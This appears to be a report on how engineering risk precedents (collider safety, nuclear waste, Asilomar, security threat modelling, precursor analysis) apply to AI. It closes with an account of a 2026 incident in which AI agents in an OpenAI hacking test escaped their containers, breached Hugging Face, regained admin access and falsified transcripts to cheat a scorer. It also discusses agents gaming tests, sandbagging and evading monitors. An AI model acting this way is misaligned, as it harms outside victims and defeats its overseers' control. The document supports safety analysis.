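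But cosmic rays hitting the Moon are not quite like collisions in a collider. Anything they create flies off at close to the speed of light and might break up before doing any harm, whereas the products of two beams meeting head-on can be almost at rest. Dar and colleagues (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered collisions between cosmic rays in space, which can also produce slow strangelets. If these were dangerous, some would have fallen into stars and destroyed them, and astronomers would have noticed.

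Dar and colleagues admitted that someone could always invent a hypothesis to defeat such an argument. For example, if strangelets were stable only up to the mass of the Earth, stars could have a harmless strange core the size of a planet that would be hard to detect. They thought this absurdly contrived and considered the collider safe "beyond reasonable doubt". Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, looked for other ways around the bounds. He reported that Busza and colleagues had by then conceded that strangelets with particular unfortunate properties could invalidate all the bounds. Besides the natural experiment, the case for safety rested on theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets, which his criticisms did not affect.

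The theoretical argument proved to be the weaker one in the case of black holes. Wilczek had assumed that no collider of the time could make one, but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* reports that later advances in string theory undermined this assumption. By the time the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was ready to start in 2008, some physicists thought it might produce microscopic black holes. They expected these to evaporate at once, but nobody had seen a black hole evaporate.

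*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) examined what would happen if black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) did not decay. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably pass straight through the Earth, so the Earth's survival is little evidence that one made in a collider would be harmless. White dwarfs and neutron stars, however, are dense enough to stop one. If such a black hole could destroy the Earth within the Sun's lifetime, it would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) added that data from an earlier collider, RHIC, had reinforced the argument against strangelets. Both colliders have since run for years without a disaster.

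### Ten thousand years underground

Engineers who bury nuclear waste have to consider a period longer than recorded history. For the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository for military waste in a salt bed under New Mexico, US regulators chose a period of 10,000 years. They required the chance of releasing more than a set amount of radioactive material over that time to be below one in ten, and the chance of releasing more than ten times that amount to be below one in 1,000.

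No nuclear waste repository had ever been closed for 10,000 years, but geologists knew a good deal about the processes involved. They could measure how salt slowly flows around buried objects, how fast metal corrodes and how brine carries dissolved plutonium. They could study Oklo in Gabon, where uranium deposits sustained natural nuclear reactions about two billion years ago and much of the resulting waste has hardly moved. In the models, waste buried in New Mexico stayed in place unless somebody drilled into it.

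Someone is quite likely to drill into the site over 10,000 years, because the region has oil and gas. Nobody can predict who will live there, what they will want or whether they will understand a warning sign. The regulators told the analysts to assume that people would keep drilling at the average rate of the past century. The resulting estimate depends on that rate being a guide to the next 10,000 years.

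In 1995 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that scientists could not estimate the probability of human intrusion into Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada. The committee recommended instead assuming that someone drills through the waste and calculating what would happen. Regulators adopted this approach. They first limited the period covered to 10,000 years, then extended it to a million years after a court rejected that limit. The government later stopped funding the project, largely because of opposition in Nevada.

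The New Mexico site opened in 1999. In February 2014 a drum there burst when the nitrate salts and organic cat litter packed inside it reacted. A small amount of plutonium and americium reached the surface, and the site received no new waste shipments for just over three years. The 10,000-year model covered the repository after closure, so this accident doesn't refute it. But it does show that people can analyse the distant future thoroughly and still miss a fairly ordinary chemical hazard in the present.

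### Containment before knowledge

When the Apollo astronauts first went to the Moon, scientists thought it almost certainly lifeless but couldn't rule out a dangerous microbe. They had no mechanism to model, so a committee of officials from several US agencies worked out a quarantine. NASA isolated the first crews for three weeks and exposed mice, plants and other organisms to lunar material. They came to no harm, and NASA dropped the quarantine after the third landing. The containment had an obvious gap, because anything in the capsule's air could have escaped when the Apollo 11 crew opened the hatch in the Pacific, before the quarantine began.

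In 2012 a European Science Foundation panel recommended that missions returning samples from Mars keep the chance of releasing a single unsterilised particle larger than a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre below one in a million. Because this limit applies to the container, the panel didn't have to estimate how likely Mars is to have life or how likely that life is to be harmful, which nobody knows how to do. No spacecraft has yet brought samples back from Mars, so the containment remains untested.

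Biologists faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when they learned to transfer genes between species. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus would escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume if containment matched the suspected danger. For riskier experiments, they wanted sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. They put off the most dangerous experiments.

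The biologists who paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 had little data for ranking the dangers. Researchers later gave mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and found that the DNA was much less infectious in this form than the virus itself. The US government had turned the Asilomar conference's recommendations into rules in 1976, and it began relaxing them a few years later. Transplanted genes are now routine in medicine and farming, and nobody has traced an epidemic to them. The early fears were exaggerated, but this doesn't show that the pause was a mistake, because biologists didn't know in 1974 how large the dangers were.

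Mirror bacteria are a current example of a hazard without precedent. Many of the molecules of life come in left- and right-handed versions, and all known organisms use the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so many might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. As Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist, puts it in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, "My left glove won't fit my right hand." The viruses and predators that limit the growth of ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria.

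Adamala and others published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. They thought the ability to make one was "at least a decade away". According to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* in The Straits Times, several of them had hoped to create mirror organisms but changed their minds because of their own analysis. That makes their judgement more persuasive than a warning from people who had never wanted to do the work.

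The argument that mirror bacteria would be dangerous starts from known biology, but nobody has observed a complete mirror organism. A mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers have also pointed out that mirrored molecules could make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. Biologists can test parts of the argument with individual mirror molecules, which are harmless because they can't reproduce, but testing all of it would mean creating a mirror organism. In a strategy summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND researchers argue that prevention has to come first because containment may be impossible once the first organism exists.

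*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, in a footnote to a ban on making biological agents more harmful. The policy says that stopping privately funded work of this kind would require further legislation. In September, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported that no government had yet passed a law against mirror life and that scientists disagreed about whether a ban was premature.

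Expert judgement also depends on the experts chosen. In June 2026 Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall assessed mirror organisms against three criteria for dangerous experiments, including whether researchers can minimise the risks, and concluded that nobody should make such organisms. In *More tedium to call out*, Wain-Hobson agrees about mirror life but complains that the pair have long supported experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which he thinks fail the same criteria. Wain-Hobson is not neutral, since he campaigns against those experiments, but his complaint is a fair warning that a list of criteria can leave most of the decision to whoever applies it.

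### What carries over to AI

Physicists could bound the risk of atmospheric ignition by showing that a fireball loses energy faster than it gains it, but no accepted theory provides a similar bound on what a trained AI model will do. Engineers can sometimes limit the model's surroundings instead. An agent on a computer with no network connection can't copy itself across the internet, whatever its aims. This limits one path to loss of control, but a company that wants the agent to manage its servers would have to give up that protection.

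There is no natural record of machines that can outthink people comparable to the one astronomers have in stars that cosmic rays have been hitting for billions of years. The record of today's AI systems is a poor substitute because developers keep replacing them with more capable ones, which may arrive within months. By contrast, the nitrogen in the air is the same as it was in 1946, and the salt in New Mexico has been there for about 250 million years.

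These hazards were also not expected to change their behaviour in response to being studied. A microbe in a Moon rock would not have hidden its harmful effects in quarantine in order to be released. The mice in the tumour-virus experiments were informative because a bacterium doesn't act differently when it is being tested. Even the future drillers at the waste sites, who are intelligent, are assumed to hit the waste by accident. If an AI system can recognise a test, a reassuring result is weaker evidence that the system is safe.

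The way analysts treated those drillers may still be the most useful precedent for deception scenarios. Nobody could estimate the chance of intrusion at Yucca Mountain, so the analysts assumed it would happen and worked out the consequences. A company can likewise assume that its coding agent will try to delete the backups and lie about it, then check whether anyone could stop it in time. The company doesn't need to estimate how often the agent would try this. The method is harder to apply to a whole society because a worldwide takeover is more difficult to specify than a single borehole.

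Overall, AI most resembles recombinant DNA in 1975. Experts can describe how harm could happen but disagree about how likely it is, and people can start with restricted systems and loosen the restrictions as evidence comes in. AI is easier to study than mirror life because researchers already have many weaker systems to experiment on. It is harder to restrict than recombinant DNA was, because the biologists who paused in 1974 were a small group and faced little commercial demand.

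The reply to the critics is therefore partly right. Engineers and scientists do analyse disasters that have never happened, so the lack of a past AI catastrophe is no reason to refuse to analyse one. But such analysis is "standard practice" only in some fields. Standing rules require it for nuclear repositories and samples returned from space, whereas the Brookhaven review followed a public scare and Berg's group acted on its own initiative.

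The precedents are also less helpful for estimating probabilities. Analysts could estimate the probability of a waste leak because they broadly agreed about how salt and brine behave, and they could dismiss atmospheric ignition because they understood where the energy would go. When they lacked an accepted mechanism or couldn't test one safely, they usually restricted the activity or proceeded in stages. This practice supports limiting an AI agent's access until tests justify expanding it, but it doesn't support a specific probability of human extinction, whether 5% or one in a million.

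## Security threat modelling as a precedent for intelligent adversaries

Security engineers work against people who, unlike physical hazards such as salt and nitrogen, can study the defences before deciding where to attack. This means engineers can't judge a lock by how long it has gone without a break-in. Instead, they use a threat model, a structured description of what an attacker wants, can do and could exploit.

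To write a threat model, an engineer states the attacker's goal, knowledge and initial access. She then lists the routes from that access to the goal and checks whether the defences block each one. She doesn't need to know how often anyone has tried such an attack. If a visitor could walk into a bank's vault, the bank should fix the door even if no visitor ever has.

Engineers usually assume that the attacker knows a lot. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured the equipment and learned how it worked. Only the key, which an army can easily change, should need to be secret. By the same principle, the company with the coding agent should assume that the agent knows how it is monitored, which is quite realistic for a model that can read the company's code.

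Checklists help engineers avoid forgetting a type of attack. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes one called STRIDE, after the initials of six kinds of threat. The engineer draws a diagram of how data moves through the system and checks each element for the six threats. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* pairs each threat with the security property that guards against it. The last column applies the list to the coding agent.

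| Threat | What the attacker does | Property at stake | Example for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claims a false identity | Authentication | It acts under an engineer's account |
| Tampering | Changes data without permission | Integrity | It edits the tests that its code must pass |
| Repudiation | Does something and then denies it | Nonrepudiation | It deletes the record of its own actions |
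| Information disclosure | Leaks sensitive data | Confidentiality | It sends code outside the company |
| Denial of service | Crashes or overloads a system | Availability | It floods the alert system |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains unauthorised powers | Authorisation | It widens its own permissions |

STRIDE is a list of attacks on computer systems, so it has no category for an AI agent that persuades a manager to leave it running, or for a company that gradually becomes unable to work without such an agent.

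### Opening a safe

Attacks often have several steps, and an attacker who can't complete one route may take another. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) shows how to diagram these routes, using a safe as the example. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, goes at the top. Below it are four methods, any one of which is enough: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later.

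Each route then branches. A burglar can learn the combination by finding it written down or by getting it from the owner, perhaps through threats, a bribe or eavesdropping. To eavesdrop successfully, the burglar must both listen to the owner's conversation and get the owner to say the combination.

Schneier marks each of the lowest entries in an attack tree as possible or impossible and works upwards. A goal that can be reached in several ways is possible if any of them is, while a goal that requires several steps is possible only if all of them are. In his example, the possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner, so the defender knows to work on those two.

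The entries can also be costs. If a goal can be reached in several ways, its cost is that of the cheapest way. If it requires several steps, its cost is their sum. For example, if listening in costs $25,000 and getting the owner to say the combination costs $50,000 (invented figures), eavesdropping costs $75,000. An owner whose safe holds $100,000 can ignore any attack that costs more than that, at least if the attacker wants a profit.

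In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack for a burglar without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. If the owner raises that person's salary and the price of a bribe rises to $80,000, the cheapest attack costs $60,000, presumably because the burglar hires thugs to threaten the person instead. The $60,000 increase in the bribe therefore adds only $40,000 to the cost of opening the safe. This calculation accounts for the burglar's change of plan, which a fault tree with fixed failure rates does not.

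The results depend on the attacker. Organised criminals may spend heavily and risk prison, while bored graduate students are unlikely to blackmail anyone. For the coding agent, an analyst could replace dollars with the permissions, skill or time that each step requires. The analyst would have to redo the tree for each new model, because a step that was impossible for one model may be possible for its successor.

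Like a fault tree, an attack tree is only as good as its list of branches. Schneier recommends giving it to someone else to extend, perhaps repeatedly over several months. He also finds that people often worry about the wrong branch. Users of PGP, a program that encrypts email, used to argue about how long its keys should be, although recording what someone typed was much easier than breaking the encryption. An AI company could make a similar mistake by studying its agent's reasoning while leaving an engineer's password in a file that the agent can read.

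### Choosing an attacker to withstand

No nuclear plant could hold off every conceivable attacker, so regulators define a "design basis threat", which specifies the attackers a plant must withstand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version includes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may have help from someone inside the plant. It also includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The exact numbers and weapons are secret. Mock attackers test the guards at each plant at least once every three years.

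Officials set the threat by judgement, using intelligence about what terrorists have done and could do, and considering what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to repel. They don't have to calculate how often such an attack will happen. In 2007 the commission left deliberate aircraft crashes out of the design basis threat, reasoning that the military and other federal agencies were responsible for stopping them. Because the commission stated this debatable limit, people could challenge it.

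An AI company or its regulator could specify an agent in the same way. The specification might describe an agent that has the skills of a good systems administrator, knows how the monitoring works and can cooperate with ten copies of itself, but cannot break standard encryption. The company would then have to show that its staff could detect and stop such an agent, and revise the specification for each new model.

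### When the attacker can do research

The US government has also tried estimating the probability of attacks. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security completed a risk assessment of bioterrorism that ranked 28 biological agents, such as anthrax. According to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), the department used an event tree much like those for nuclear reactors. Experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, such as terrorists choosing a particular target, choosing a particular pathogen and managing to obtain it. The department multiplied these probabilities and combined the result with estimates of casualties.

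The department had asked the National Research Council (2008), which advises the government on science, for an outside review. The reviewers found mathematical errors and needless complexity, but they objected mainly to treating terrorists' decisions as random events, like earthquakes. For decisions this complex, they wrote, the probability that an adversary chooses an action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". They recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it.

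Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, explain how predicting an attack can change which attack a terrorist chooses. Suppose that experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, and a terrorist learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender is probably ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work. He picks the middle one, so his response to the ranking makes it wrong. A different terrorist, unsure what would succeed, might choose the attack that the experts thought most likely to work. Their ranking would then be correct even if they had drawn it up at random.

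Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks. Both sides believe that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an unprepared target. The defender can prepare heavily for one attack, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly for both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000.

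If the attacker chooses B because it is more likely to work, the defender should prepare heavily for B. This saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for preparing lightly for both. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. He uses B if it will, which has a 60% chance, and otherwise tries A, which has a 30% chance of working. Preparing heavily for B still saves 540,000 lives, but preparing lightly for both now saves 576,000. The defender estimated each attack's chance of success correctly but did not account for what the attacker could learn.

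Even a long record of attacks can mislead. Brown and Cox invent a record in which type A attacks succeed 46% of the time and type B attacks 11%, so a defender would probably guard against type A. But elite attackers succeed 50% of the time with type A and 91% with type B, while ordinary attackers succeed 5% and 10% of the time. Type B is easier for both groups, and only looked harder because the elite attackers had nearly always chosen type A. A defender who pushed attackers towards type B would roughly double each group's success rate. An AI company that pooled incidents involving strong and weak models could make the same kind of mistake.

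Brown and Cox both sat on the committee that reviewed the bioterrorism assessment, so their paper doesn't independently confirm the committee's findings, though their examples are simple enough for anyone to check. Parnell and colleagues, who were also on the committee, make a weaker argument. They say the department's method would have rated the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a negligible risk, because multiplying the small probabilities of each choice by the number of deaths would have given a very small number. But any one detailed scenario is unlikely, and a complete tree adds up all the scenarios, so the total may still be large.

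The department defended itself against the National Research Council (NRC) in *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008). It said that experts disagreed about whether probabilistic risk assessment suits terrorism, and that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims when they estimated the probabilities. Brown and Cox later answered this kind of defence in a reply to a critic, arguing that asking analysts to allow for an attacker's knowledge may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things that the analysts don't.

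The department had a better objection to the committee's proposed alternative, models in which the attacker observes the defences and picks the most damaging response. It said this assumes that terrorists know which choices will do the most damage, when even the government's own models can't always predict that. An analyst would need to know what damage the terrorists expect to do, and the department had no such data.

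Adaptation would also undermine an estimate of how often the coding agent attempts a harmful change. If the agent responds to the monitoring, a rate measured under last month's monitoring may not hold this month. Training could have a similar effect even if the agent plans nothing. If its developers penalise only the violations they detect, the agent may learn to avoid those and continue committing the kinds they miss. The developers would then see fewer violations even if the total had not fallen.

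### Which way the harm goes

Khlaaf objects that threat modelling is meant to protect a system from its environment, especially from attackers, whereas safety frameworks are meant to protect the environment from the system. She therefore argues that an analysis of the harm an AI system might do should start with a safety framework. She also criticises AI researchers for borrowing scoring schemes from security, because the scores are subjective and rate individual vulnerabilities rather than the design.

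Distinguishing attacks from other failures is useful because an analyst who looked only for attackers would miss the rest. For example, a model can be completely secure against hackers and still give a patient the wrong dose.

But the direction of harm depends on where the analyst draws the system boundary. If the system is the model, a deleted backup is harm that the model does to its environment. If the system is the company's computers, the agent is one of their users, and the company needs to protect the computers from the agent. Nuclear security doesn't fit the distinction neatly either, because guards protect the reactor from attackers so that the reactor won't harm the public. Khlaaf allows for such overlaps, writing that a threat can count as a type of hazard and that threat modelling can be part of a larger safety assessment. Her objection therefore rules out using a threat model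 as the whole analysis, but not as part of it.

Security engineers already plan for insiders, users with legitimate access who might misuse it. They give insiders only the access they need, require a second person to approve dangerous actions, and keep records that insiders can't edit. A bank can require two people to open the vault without first working out which clerks would steal. An AI company can likewise restrict its agent without first determining the agent's goals.

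The comparison is imperfect because an employer can check a clerk's history, and the clerk knows that stealing could mean prison. Brown and Cox point out that deterrence matters in security but plays no role in risk assessments of safety systems. It isn't clear whether deterrence applies to an AI agent. The prospect of being shut down might make it behave, make no difference, or give it a reason to hide what it does. Requiring a second approver may also add little protection if the approver is another copy of the same model.

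In other ways, an agent is easier to study than a clerk, because the company can put it in the same situation a thousand times, changing one detail each time, and then erase its memory. These tests may reveal something even if the agent sometimes recognises them.

In 2013, Leveson and William Young, a US Air Force officer, introduced STPA-Sec, a method that combines the safety and security views. The analyst follows the steps of ordinary STPA but considers malice as well as accidents as possible causes of a dangerous command.

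Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, shows why it helps to define a hazard by the physical harm rather than by its cause. The worm made centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant run at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings. An analyst could describe the hazard as a centrifuge spinning faster than its rotor can stand. Malware, a programming error or a broken sensor could cause this, and a mechanical speed limit would help against all three. An analyst who looked only for hackers might have improved the plant's passwords without adding a speed limit.

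Applying STPA-Sec to the coding agent leaves H-1 unchanged. The causes of a late order to stop the agent would include a slow approval process, an outsider who has taken over the agent, and an agent with aims of its own. The losses can fall on the company or on people outside it, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between Khlaaf's two directions. But to decide whether a control is good enough, the analyst still has to judge how capable the adversary is.

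### An attacker with unknown aims

Most security engineers have no doubt that attackers exist. Banks, for example, have been robbed many times and know what robbers want. *Defining the analytical complexity of decision problems under uncertainty* (2024) uses the term "known adversary" for a rational agent whose objectives and capabilities the decision-maker knows, and lists game theory among the ways to deal with one.

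An AI agent doesn't fit this definition well. Its developers can't tell from its design what it aims to do, and it may have no stable aims. Models have sometimes acted against instructions, but an agent can do that without pursuing a plan.

Game theorists can handle some of this uncertainty. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* (2019) describes a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that doesn't assume common knowledge between the two sides. The defender can be unsure what the attacker wants, but still has to estimate how likely each possibility is. Intelligence services can base such estimates on terrorists' statements and past attacks, but an analyst would have to guess much more about a future AI model.

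A model's ability to carry out an attack is easier to investigate than its intent. A company can ask a model to attack an isolated copy of the company's systems and see how far it gets. The test may understate what the model can do, for example if the testers give it poor instructions or it deliberately underperforms. The company needn't worry much about the model's aims if it has good reason to think the model couldn't succeed. If the model could succeed, the company needs either good evidence about those aims or controls that work whatever they are.

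### Whether assuming the worst can be tested

The assumption that a model is hostile and can hide its hostility seems impossible to disprove by observing the model, because a clever enemy would also behave well. Security experts have made similar complaints about worst-case thinking. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised assessments that focused on unlikely catastrophes and gave little or no consideration to what was known about actual adversaries.

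Whether the complaint applies to AI depends on what the analyst claims. If the purpose is to test the defences, "the agent will try to delete the backups" is only a premise. "If the agent tried, nobody would stop it in time" is a prediction that the company can check. Khlaaf notes that in cybersecurity, "red teaming" means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond, whereas AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs. To check the prediction, the company needs the cybersecurity kind. A security engineer could play the agent and try to delete the backups on a copy of the system, without warning the people on duty. Stopping the engineer every time would be good evidence against the prediction, at least for an agent with the same abilities as the engineer.

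A claim about what an intelligent adversary could do becomes untestable if the analyst responds to every successful defence by imagining a cleverer agent. To avoid this, the analyst should fix the agent's abilities before the test and say what evidence would justify changing them. Nuclear regulators fix attackers' abilities when they write a design basis threat. Designing controls also requires fixed abilities, because every control is equally useless against an attacker who can do anything.

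A failed test would show that the company is vulnerable, but not that its agent is hostile. An unlocked bank vault isn't evidence that any of the clerks is a thief. So a threat model can justify locking down the backups, but it can't support a claim that AI systems will probably turn against their developers.

The agent in the specification would need abilities that analysts have never been able to observe to carry out a worldwide takeover. Analysts could test individual defences, such as whether a power company can restore its control systems after losing them. But they would have to infer from those tests how the defences would work together, and a capable attacker might look for connections they had missed.

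## Incidents and experiments as precursor data

No AI system is known to have taken over a country, but in July 2026 AI agents broke out of a test and into another company's servers. Engineers call such an event a precursor, because it completes part of the path to a disaster without reaching it. In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West objected that evidence about models undermining safeguards was only hypothetical. Such evidence now includes real events, but precursors don't automatically give engineers a failure rate.

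### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The review group that criticised Rasmussen's reactor study in 1978 also recommended analysing real precursors as carefully as he had analysed hypothetical accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program the following summer, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). For each near miss, the program's analysts estimate how likely damage to the reactor core was, given what had already gone wrong.

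In the invented reactor, emergency cooling fails if both pumps fail, a valve sticks or an operator switches it off by mistake. If a cooling pipe breaks and one pump fails, but the other pump saves the core, the analyst treats the broken pipe and the failed pump as certain and gives everything that worked its usual chance of failing. Adding one in 20 for the second pump, one in 200 for the valve and one in 400 for the operator gives a chance of almost 6% that the core would have melted, which is called the "conditional core damage probability".

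Analysts can also score a fault in equipment that was never needed while it was faulty. Suppose inspectors find that one pump would not have worked during a month in which no pipe broke. A pipe breaks on average once in 1,000 years, so the chance of a break in that month was about one in 12,000. The faulty pump raised the chance that cooling would fail after a break from 1% to almost 6%. It therefore added about four in a million to the chance of a core melting.

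The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) generally counts an event as a precursor if the estimated chance of core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In June 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the main supply of water that carries heat away from the reactor, and operators mistakenly cut off the emergency supply as well. A relief valve then failed to close properly. The operators recovered, and analysts put the chance of core damage at one in 100. In 2002 they put it at six in 1,000 for several faults at the same plant, including cracked nozzles and damage to the top of the reactor vessel, although no accident had occurred. No later event had reached the "significant" level by July 2024.

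These scores depend on a good supply of reports. Plants must report certain events to the regulator, and a contractor screens 100 to 200 of the reports each year, discarding about 85%. Analysts examine the rest, adjusting a risk model of the plant to match what happened if necessary. The plant's operator has 30 days to comment on any event the analysts classify as a precursor.

Precursor estimates also depend on the model of the plant. Analysts can calculate that a failed pump adds four in a million to the estimated chance of a disaster only because they have worked out what the pump does, what else could do its job and how often that backup would fail. Real events can also reveal mistakes in the model, such as an overlooked weakness shared by two safeguards, so analysts use them to correct it.

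### From a missing file to another company's servers

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must use that vulnerability to retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its customers from using models for hacking, to measure what the models could do without them.

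METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day that OpenAI published a technical report on what went wrong. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI.

The system consisted of tens of thousands of agents, the containers that were supposed to isolate them, the network controls, and the staff who responded to alerts. It also included Artifactory, a shared store from which the agents could install software. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

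One possible wording of the hazard is "agents can act on systems outside the test, and nobody can stop them in time". This state already existed well before July.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another in the software store, at first to ask for a missing file | Found the notes' origin only in a later investigation |
| 26 May | Used a flaw in the store to reach the internet | A team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access at around this time |
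| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store | Traced an alert to ExploitGym, but advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it became unavailable | Found the intrusion, rebuilt the store and blocked the route that the agents had used |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up new message boards | Had allowed the tests to resume |
| 10–13 July | Found Hugging Face users' credentials and broke into the company's systems | Did not yet know that OpenAI's agents were involved |
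| 19–20 July | Gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's own machines | Responded to an alert, stopped the tests and made the connection with Hugging Face |

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents attacked it using flaws in its systems and credentials that its users had accidentally made public. In less than 13 hours they went from running code on one part of its infrastructure to having administrator access across several clusters. They took private data and four private code repositories, and took over a program belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

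OpenAI's repair of 6 July removed a cause but left the hazard in place. Staff took away a shared credential and blocked the vulnerable parts of the store, but the agents could still reach a service with internet access. The agents found another way through within two days of the rebuilt store going online.

Carlucci and colleagues say an order to stop an agent might come too late because company procedure delays it or because a warning doesn't reach the people who could act. Something like the second happened here. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July. In June, responders had known about the message board and judged that the test could continue.

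OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later.

The danger on OpenAI's side outlasted those agents. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left in the software store and used them to regain administrator access. An analyst who assumed that a run's effects end when the run does would have missed this danger.

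OpenAI says its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for, and another model might write less about its plans.

### Real victims, but no lasting escape

The July events meet the usual engineering criteria for an accident. A system entered a dangerous state that led to a loss, and investigators could trace how this happened. The agents acted without authorisation, containment failed, and people outside OpenAI suffered the consequences. The agents gained substantial control over part of OpenAI's infrastructure.

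Once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and began rebuilding the compromised machines. By 23 July they had reported shutting down all work that used the research model's family, but they later found one more version from that family and shut it down on 29 July. The incident was a serious loss of control in the sense that mattered to Hugging Face, but OpenAI was able to recover from it.

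The reports also contain little evidence of hostility towards people. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR found that agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat. This motive may matter little to a company whose data they stole, but analysts should still record it, because an agent's willingness to harm strangers to pass a test is weak evidence that it wants power over them.

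The agents worked out how to generate the flags within hours, but believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They therefore spent days looking for ways to falsify the record. OpenAI had not installed any such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

Some agents succeeded in falsifying transcripts on a small scale. METR found false records of what a command had done in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. All the cases it found were obvious trials of the technique, but it could not rule out subtler falsifications. In the cases it examined, the agents' reasoning about altering transcripts concerned the automated scorer rather than human readers. Whatever the agent's reason, an altered record could also have misled a person who relied on it.

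### A faulty test or a learned habit

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier, caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. The impossible tasks clearly mattered, since the 198 of 898 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that could have solved its task properly would have had less reason to look for another way.

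Anthropic's incidents also involved faulty tests. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems.

A faulty task explains why an agent was stuck, but not why it responded by breaking into somebody's servers. OpenAI's investigation suggests that training had encouraged this kind of response. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, although the website had no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI also reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that such probing of forbidden infrastructure had become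 more common as training went on.

METR adds that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, citing an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. This suggests the behaviour wasn't limited to OpenAI's models or to one badly configured software store, but it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

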